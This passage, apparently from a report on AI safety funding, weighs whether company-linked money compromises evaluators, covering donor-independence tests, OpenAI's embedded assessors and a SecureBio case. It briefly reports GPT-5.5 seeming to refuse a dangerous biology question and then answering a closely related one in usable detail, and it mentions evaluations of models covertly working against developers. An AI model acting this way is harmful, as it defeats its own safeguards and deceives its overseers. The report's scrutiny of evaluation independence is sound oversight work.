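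AVERI's exception is reasonable because an engineer who pays for a campaign to audit her own employer is unlikely to be acting on its behalf. METR has more reason to refuse such gifts because it assesses particular companies, and a harsh assessment could reduce the value of those donors' shares. AVERI mainly works on how audits should be done and does not plan to become a regular auditor.

Both organisations accept in-kind support, METR as free tokens and AVERI as API credits. AVERI takes no cash from the leading developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). A company could withdraw this help after a critical report. Regulation can reduce that risk. Kahn notes that a European Union code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

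Other organisations limit company money instead of refusing it. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its yearly total. The cap also covers "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers". That would include the OpenAI Foundation if the Foundation acts for the company, but its critics and defenders disagree about whether it does. The cap is part of a consulting policy, so FAR.AI may not apply it to gifts.

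Apollo Research does almost the opposite of METR. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks companies to pay a fair price for evaluations but refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any company whose models it tests or expects to test. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Yet Apollo is a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, which four companies pay into. If it tests models from any of them, it must regard a pooled fund's grant as separate from a company's.

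Refusing AI company money is not the norm across the field. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, says it gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has funding and contracts from AI companies such as Google. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls itself "philanthropically-funded". CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org among donors of $1 million to $10 million, the AI Safety Fund among those of $200,000 to $499,999, and Microsoft in a lower band. The centre evidently considers company gifts philanthropy.

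### Four tests of independence

These policies draw the line in different places, and a tracker has to choose one too. The tests below become stricter as they go on, and a funder must pass each to reach the next:

1. The payer is not an AI company.
2. The funder does not share directors with an AI company.
3. The funder's endowment does not consist mainly of an AI company's shares.
4. The funder's donors do not own shares in an AI company.

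| Source of money | First test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid directly by Google DeepMind, OpenAI or another developer | 1 | The company pays |
| AI Safety Fund and Alignment Project | 1, for the companies' shares | Foundations and others pay the rest |
| OpenAI's non-profit in 2024, now the OpenAI Foundation | 2 | Its directors also sit on OpenAI's board |
| Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund | 3 at the latest | Anthropic plans to give it 5% of the company's shares |
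| Anthropic's founders and staff | 4 | They own shares in their employer |
| Coefficient Giving | 4, at least until 2025 | Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 4, if Tallinn kept his shares | He invested in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | 4, if Eric Schmidt kept his shares | He invested in Anthropic |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4, in part | Open Philanthropy supplied some of its money |

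The first test is the easiest to apply, but it is also the easiest to avoid because a company can pay through a charity it controls. Under it, a tracker would exclude OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project but keep every grant from the OpenAI Foundation.

The second test would exclude the Foundation even if critics such as Weissman are wrong about its power over the company, because a donor's independence depends more on the company's influence over the donor. People who owe duties to OpenAI's business also sit on the board that decides how much the Foundation gives to researchers who may criticise OpenAI.

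Coefficient Giving passes the second test today, but narrowly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). A tracker that applied the test year by year might have to exclude Open Philanthropy's grants from that period. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* lists him as one of Coefficient's five directors. He is not known to be a director of Anthropic, so Coefficient passes the test as worded. If the test also covered senior employees, it would exclude Coefficient, the largest funder in the field.

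The third test needs the word "mainly" because almost any foundation with a broad share portfolio owns some Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company). Having a few per cent of its portfolio in each gives it little reason to protect either. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has nearly all its wealth in one company, and Anthropic's planned fund would be in a similar position. The fund's 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press article published by KSL. If Anthropic's directors also ran the fund, it would fail the second test.

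### The older donors' shares in Anthropic

In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, then a new company, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also took part, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). This does not establish how much each of them invested.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, KSL reports, citing a spokesperson's statement to The New York Times. The couple no longer gain when Anthropic's shares rise, but the non-profit does if it has kept them. If Anthropic shares are its main asset, its grants would fail the third test, which is less strict than the one Moskovitz failed as an individual investor. Selling the shares would end the link, but outsiders can't check for a sale without knowing which non-profit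 received them.

It is less clear what Tallinn and Schmidt did with their shares. Either may have sold early or given shares away. If they kept them, shares bought in 2021 could now be worth many times what they paid and make up a large part of their wealth.

If Tallinn and Moskovitz both held their shares throughout 2023, the fourth test would therefore leave only about $4 million of the $80 million that McAleese counted for that year, and some of that $4 million came from Open Philanthropy. The test would also disqualify donors that METR accepts. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences for its support and has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

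The test could also exclude money that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Moskovitz first made his fortune at Facebook, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, so those early grants can't have come from gains on Anthropic shares. But a tracker would also have to find out whether Moskovitz still owns shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company.

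Coefficient also has more donors to check than it used to. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and her husband. Nobody publishes a list of what those donors own.

The overlap between safety donors and AI investors is partly deliberate, since some people invested in a laboratory hoping it would develop AI more safely than its rivals. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* examines the tension this creates in a community that promotes safety partly through the laboratories building highly capable AI.

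### Money from the stock market listings

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion. According to KSL, they were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing, nearly three times as much, although the founders had not promised a larger percentage.

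Anthropic's staff may also give a lot. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports, citing the Financial Times, that more than 60 current and former employees have signed a pledge to donate 10%. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. A tracker would have to split a matched gift, because Anthropic's half fails the first test and the employee's half fails only the fourth.

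In September 2026 Berger gave Smith a much larger projection. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares, they could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend annually. He based the figure on a model by Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, who expected $370 billion in new charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of them each year.

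The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires* breaks Ransohoff's sum into $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion through Anthropic's matching programme. The OpenAI Foundation's money would fail the second test, the founders' gifts would fail the fourth, and the matching shares would fail the first. A tracker that applied all four tests would leave out the whole $40 billion.

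The projection covers every kind of cause, from malaria to animal welfare, so it is a poor guide to how much AI safety will receive. Its total also depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation. Spending 10% of $220 billion would mean $22 billion a year, but the Foundation planned only about $1 billion for the year to March 2027. If it stayed at that level and everyone else spent 10%, the yearly total would be about $16 billion. For comparison, Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

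Anthropic has listed its shares, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so researchers probably received little of the new money in 2026. Ben Morton Wright, who founded a philanthropy consultancy, told Spear's before the listing that he had seen no hard evidence of donors committing billions to the big problems.

The safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, Transformer reports. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

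### Owning shares and controlling grants

Defenders of the older donors can reply that owning a company's shares doesn't give the company control over the owner's grants. Anthropic can't dismiss Tallinn from his own philanthropy or veto a grant to one of its critics, and it has no obvious way to stop him from funding more reports it objects to. His money therefore fits the original purpose of excluding company-linked money, which was to measure scrutiny that companies can't end.

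The reply is good, but the donor still has an interest of their own. Even without pressure from the company, a shareholder may avoid funding work that could lower the shares' value. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported the accusation. The refusal alone proves little, because a funder can reject a campaign for many other reasons, including doubts about whether it works. Coefficient's support for Redwood doesn't settle the question either, because Redwood investigated OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. A grant for an equally awkward investigation of Anthropic would be better evidence of independence.

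Holding shares in AI companies can also make a funder's budget unreliable. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A serious accident could lower AI companies' share prices and shrink safety budgets just when researchers had most to investigate. Donors can largely avoid this risk by selling the shares and diversifying, but OpenAI and its Foundation would still share directors even if the Foundation sold most of its stock.

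The reply therefore works well for outside investors such as Tallinn and Schmidt, and fairly well for an ordinary employee, who usually keeps vested shares after leaving the company. It is much weaker for Anthropic's founders, who run the company their donations might help scrutinise, and it fails for the OpenAI Foundation. A sensible exclusion rule would use the first three tests and also exclude donors who help run an AI company. Outside investors would stay in the total, with their holdings published beside their grants. That would require Tallinn and Schmidt to say whether they still own Anthropic shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna to name the non-profit that received theirs.

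## Does company-linked money change what grantees study and say?

The argument for leaving company-linked money out of the total depends partly on a suspicion that such money changes the research it pays for. A funder could choose which questions researchers study or restrict what they publish. Grantees could also soften their findings without being asked, in the hope of another grant.

To see whether company money changes which topics get studied, an outsider can compare the topics of company-funded research with those of other research or, better, the proposals that a company-backed fund rejected with those it accepted. Contracts, withdrawn papers and differences between a draft and the published version would reveal whether funders control what grantees publish. It is hardest to detect grantees softening their own findings, because nobody has to write anything down. The best test would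 be to have two groups evaluate the same model by the same methods, one hoping for the developer's money and one not, and compare their reports.

### Which questions get funded

Companies clearly influence the topics of their own grants. OpenAI listed the questions that most interested it when it opened the Superalignment programme, and the AI Safety Fund at first paid only for research on models already in use. It is less clear whether this money draws researchers away from questions companies would prefer to leave unstudied, or only adds work that nobody would otherwise have done.

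Health research has the longest record on how company money affects research. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared topics by type of sponsor and found that companies favoured work on products and processes they could sell. Seven drew on internal company documents, which showed companies steering whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who generally knew that sponsors could affect their priorities. The internal documents are the most damaging evidence, and outsiders have no comparable documents for AI safety grants.

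*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias.

That pattern could mean that companies avoid embarrassing subjects, but it could also arise because company researchers can study a model before anyone else has it. The papers also came from the companies' own staff, so they don't show how a grant affects a professor. Most AI safety donors want to fund alignment and testing, so if companies do pull research towards these subjects, the work that loses out may be mainly outside AI safety philanthropy.

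*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and these papers increasingly cited one another. Company-funded researchers may therefore be giving less attention to other people's work, although researchers with similar interests tend to cite each other whoever funds them.

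Neither study isolates safety grants. A better study would follow applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant and compare what they published afterwards. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted, and those applicants would make a useful comparison group, though the study would measure the effect of the project's whole funding pool, including its public money.

### A benchmark that OpenAI owned

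Restrictions on publication are easier to document, and the best-known dispute in AI concerns who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

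In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on a forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

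Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch withheld those solutions so it could check whether a model did suspiciously well on the problems whose answers OpenAI held. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

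There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

OpenAI ordered a product and received it, so its payment was a purchase and would not count as philanthropy under any of the rules discussed so far. The payment is still useful evidence about company money. Secrecy alone was enough to mislead readers, who judged an impressive score without knowing that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Publishing the contract's main terms at the start would have prevented most of the trouble.

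### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed much more about its next large arrangement with outside evaluators. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work with its internal models and systems. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it had signed that month.

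The four organisations work on quite different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Probably a fee, given its usual policy | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not clear | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
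| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Takes no company funding, but uses free tokens | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the clearest terms. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, while OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. Apollo Research normally charges for its evaluations but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. A fee on those terms can be quite safe for a single evaluation, but the evaluator may still want the company to hire it again.

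Goodfire is the hardest to see as an outside check. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. A supplier can do valuable safety work, but a tracker should classify any fee the supplier receives as an ordinary purchase.

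OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably limits on how soon an assessor can take certain other work. OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. But OpenAI has more reason to look for assessors who might pass its secrets to a rival than for those who hope to work at OpenAI, so the assessors' own policies have to cover the second kind of conflict. METR, for example, promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove.

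### Who decides what the public sees

OpenAI's control over the evidence is a larger problem than its payments. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may be the most capable, and a company may give them wide access to its systems long before customers see them.

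OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't get the logs, Apollo could report the refusal but not the failure.

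The right to report a refusal still matters a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the deal. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. METR and Redwood Research had a weaker right in an earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reported that OpenAI received their full 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently. The November terms are therefore better than the summer's, at least for Apollo and Transluce.

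Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a model's release, so a damaging result could have consequences even if it never became public. But that would depend on the committee acting on evidence that outsiders could not see.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors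 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported both sides.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further in its criticism, arguing that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. However, its description of the limits on access largely agrees with what the assessors themselves have published. Transluce, for example, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

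Some of OpenAI's conditions are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company asked assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers often give companies this time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But a company can misuse the delay, so assessors need a fixed date after which they can publish.

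An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access to its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each developer a private report. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. METR plans to repeat the process and will have to ask for access again, much as a grantee applies for another grant. That gives METR a reason to soften its findings, but it isn't evidence that METR has done so.

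### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had to consider both a grant and a fee. Its Detection division looks for new outbreaks, and its AI division tests models from many companies, including OpenAI. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million. If this was part of the $130 million in AI resilience grants that the Foundation was finalising in June, it accounts for about 13% of the total.

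Detection sequences the DNA and RNA in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding beforehand what to look for, so it could notice an engineered pathogen that no standard test covers. The grant will expand this monitoring and deliver results faster.

The talks began in May 2025 between a member of the Detection team and Yonadav Shavit, the OpenAI employee whose name appears on Schmidt Sciences' team pages. The team's first reaction was that OpenAI could start by not building models that could help someone cause a pandemic. Their colleague thought this was a fair point, but that other companies would keep building such models if OpenAI stopped. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the Foundation, where the discussions continued.

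SecureBio has several safeguards. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and the AI division has published a conflict of interest policy. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the Foundation formal control over what SecureBio says about any model. According to the Detection employee, Shavit asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure the grant would not influence the AI division.

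The AI division's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 tested these safeguards. The division's leaders knew that the Foundation had been considering the grant for months and seemed favourable but had not decided, and they published a critical assessment anyway. On several benchmarks, the model's own safeguards did not really work, because the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one in enough detail to give the user what they had asked for.

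This is good evidence that the pending grant did not silence SecureBio, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, since nobody knows how the assessment would have read without the grant. The account also comes from someone who works for the division that received the money. It is only one case, and the cases that become public will tend to be reassuring, because an organisation that toned down a report while waiting for a grant would be unlikely to tell anyone.

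The same employee does not think the danger has passed. He worries less about an explicit demand than about judgements slowly becoming more generous, even though nobody asks for anything and each one seems reasonable. He has promised to speak out, and to resign if necessary, should anyone use Detection's funding to pressure the AI division. That promise would help against a threat, but not much against a gradual change that the people involved may not notice.

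He also argues that evaluation fees create a closer link than the grant. The company whose models SecureBio tests usually pays for the work, and OpenAI covered the cost of the GPT-5.5 assessment. A fee goes directly to the people who write the report. This complicates the debate about totals, because fees never count as philanthropy. A tracker could exclude every company-linked grant and still miss the closest financial tie between evaluators and developers.

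SecureBio's AI division has another link of this kind. SecureBio's grant from the AI Safety Fund pays for tests of whether AI agents could help cause large-scale harm, a subject much closer to the AI division's work than to Detection's. The fund separates grantees from any single company, but the separation between SecureBio's divisions offers no protection in this case.

His greatest concern is that OpenAI could use the Foundation's grant as political cover, citing it when asked what the company is doing about biological risk, even though the money came from the Foundation. If that eased the pressure for more demanding measures, such as slowing development or strengthening safeguards, the grant could do harm without changing SecureBio's research. He has urged people to keep pressing OpenAI and to support regulation.

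A related worry is that companies will take more risks if they believe outside defences have improved. He considers this effect real but small, because the monitoring covers only one route to mass harm and would not stop an attack from starting. Companies also have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. His view seems right for a single $17.2 million grant, but it would need to be reconsidered if the Foundation came to pay for most of the world's early warning of pandemics.

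### What sponsorship does to medical studies

Medicine has much better measurements of the effect of company money, because thousands of trials address similar questions with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) brings together 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

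The main results are risk ratios, where 1 would mean that both groups of studies were equally likely to reach a favourable result.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
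| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would do so. Sponsored studies were also more likely to have conclusions that their own results did not support (last row of the table), which is close to what softening would look like in an AI evaluation.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the difference. A company can still get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving bad results unpublished. The AI equivalent would be a careful test for abilities that the developer already knows its model lacks.

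The Cochrane figures do not prove that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. Similarly, an AI company may fund researchers who already think well of it. Its grantees would then speak of it more favourably than other researchers do, even if the money had changed nobody's mind.

The closest parallel in AI is a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model. Like a drug company, it has a product whose sales or release could depend on the result. The comparison is much weaker for a grant to a mathematician whose theorems do not concern any company's model, and it would be a mistake to apply a figure such as 1.34 to the Alignment Project. A Foundation grant to SecureBio's Detection division falls in between, because SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, but not as part of the research the grant funds.

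The medical evidence is also weakest on harms, which are what AI safety evaluators mostly look for. The confidence interval for harms runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might be less likely than others to report favourable results on harms, or almost three times as likely. AI safety evaluators have no large collection of comparable tests by different sponsors. Paid evaluators do report bad news, as SecureBio did about GPT-5.5, but a few critical findings cannot show whether they are critical as often as unpaid evaluators would be.

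### Putting distance between payer and researcher

Most of the remedies separate whoever pays from whoever chooses the research or judges the results. An outside body can select the grants, as the UK AI Security Institute does for the Alignment Project. This mainly protects the choice of research questions. It does less to keep grantees from softening what they say if they know which companies pay and expect to apply again.

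The tobacco industry showed how a company can get around outside review of its grants. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, with a board of outside scientists to review its grants. Documents from lawsuits revealed that the industry's lawyers had also chosen "special projects" that bypassed the board's normal review. Much of the research the board did approve had little to do with whether smoking caused disease. Anyone judging a company-backed fund should therefore ask whether the outside experts see every grant and whether they can choose the research topics as well as the recipients.

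The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a more encouraging example. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have funded its air pollution research in roughly equal shares. Its research committee selects the studies, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit its sponsors.

In the 1990s, as the government prepared stricter limits on fine particles in the air, industry groups disputed two large studies that had linked the particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, although car makers supplied about half of the institute's budget and had an interest in the opposite result.

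That is a single case without a controlled comparison, but it shows that a jointly funded body can publish unwelcome results on an important question. It also relied on conditions that AI safety does not yet have. The institute already had a long record, many car makers shared the cost, and the researchers got the full data. The Alignment Project also mixes public and company money, but it does not investigate whether its backers' products are dangerous.

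The best experimental evidence on how payment affects reporting comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy.

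Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not separate the effect of the central fee from that of the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to check than AI, because an inspector can measure a chimney again, while two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive them.

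Even so, AI developers could copy much of the arrangement. They could pay into a common pool, and a public body would choose an evaluator for each model and pay it from that pool. A second evaluator could repeat part of the work. The money would still be evaluation fees, so it would not count toward the philanthropic total. But the arrangement would weaken the tie that SecureBio's employee considers the closest, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a particular company to get its next job.

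An endowment goes further by removing the need for another grant. An evaluator given $100 million could spend 5% a year, or $5 million, indefinitely. The gift would equal about 0.06% of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end assets. There is little direct evidence on how much an endowment changes what researchers say, and a badly run organisation with guaranteed income would be hard to correct. A smaller step is to pay several years of funding upfront. Schmidt Sciences instead decides each year whether to continue funding its large projects, which helps it stop failing work but leaves grantees more anxious to please.

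An endowment would also have to be cash, or shares that the evaluator could sell at once. If the Foundation gave an evaluator OpenAI shares and the evaluator kept them, its budget would rise and fall with the share price of the company it was supposed to test.

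## How the totals change under each counting rule

The rows of Manifund's bulletin, as it stood on 1 November 2026, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Company-linked money makes almost no difference to the 2025 total but could make up about a tenth of the 2026 total. Excluding donors who own AI shares would reduce both totals far more.

The totals below allow for double counting, money for other causes and funders missing from the bulletin.

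| Year | All outside grants | Without AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation | Also without donors who own AI shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $80–83 million | $80 million | $0–4 million |
| 2024, Coefficient Giving missing | $46–91 million | $41–85 million | $0–44 million |
| 2025 | $514–577 million | $510–575 million | $0–119 million |
| 2026, expected | $1.08–1.79 billion | $1.05–1.60 billion | $0–0.49 billion |

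The ranges in the last column start at zero because no donor has shown that they own no AI shares. The upper figures count every donor not known to have bought AI shares, including several funds that don't name their donors.

Whether Dustin Moskovitz satisfies the rule affects that column the most. If moving his Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 is enough, Coefficient Giving's grants count, which adds $351–409 million for 2025 and $792 million to $1 billion for 2026. In October 2026, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. That policy covers new investments but leaves open what happened to the old ones.

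The 2023 figures start from McAleese's three funds, while the 2025 figures include more funders and use a looser definition of AI safety, so part of the growth comes from the broader count. The upper figure for 2023 adds all $2.6 million that OpenAI's non-profit granted that year, though some of it probably had nothing to do with safety.

The 2024 totals are missing their largest number, Coefficient's AI safety giving. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts it at about $50 million in one place and $65 million a year in another. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Coefficient's own comparison with climate giving, which implies at least $450 million for the whole field that year. If Coefficient gave only $65 million, other donors must have given at least $385 million, and no published list shows close to that much. The two figures are probably several times too low, so it seems better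 to leave the gap.

### What Manifund's figures rest on

The bulletin has 13 rows, several for funders that barely existed in 2023. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the Astralis Foundation is a British one that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons runs shared grant rounds, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) tries to fill urgent gaps. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers co-founded.

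All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 expected | 2026 corrected | Basis for the 2026 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 792–1,000 | Plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 33–188 | Manifund's guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60–200 | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30–100 | An upper limit for all its causes |
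| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 60–100 | Target in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 31–64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 38–43 | Its own forecast |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 25–40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 6–20 | Manifund's guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0–11 | Grants to 1 November, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | 0–10 | Guess from a multi-year pledge |
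| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 5 | Gifts to 1 November, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 4 | Mainly its predecessor's last money |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 1,084–1,785 | |

Much of the 2026 column is forecast. By November, published grants and recommendations accounted for only about $535 million of it:

- Coefficient's two public lists showed $287 million, and it had announced another $160 million for Resolution.
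- The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $63 million.
- The OpenAI Foundation had given SecureBio $17 million.
- Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund made up most of the rest.

Other grants have surely gone out unannounced, but more than two-thirds of the $1.85 billion has no public record yet.

Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general. In 2025, its dedicated AI fund made up 79% of the money on the two lists that Manifund combines. Applying that share to the $1 billion would put AI at $792 million for 2026. Some of Coefficient's spending may be hard to classify because its planned investments would send cash to an AI or biosecurity company and shares to a malaria charity. A careless tracker could count the cash under AI safety and the shares under malaria. According to the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient expects to put hundreds of millions of dollars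 into such companies by the end of 2027.

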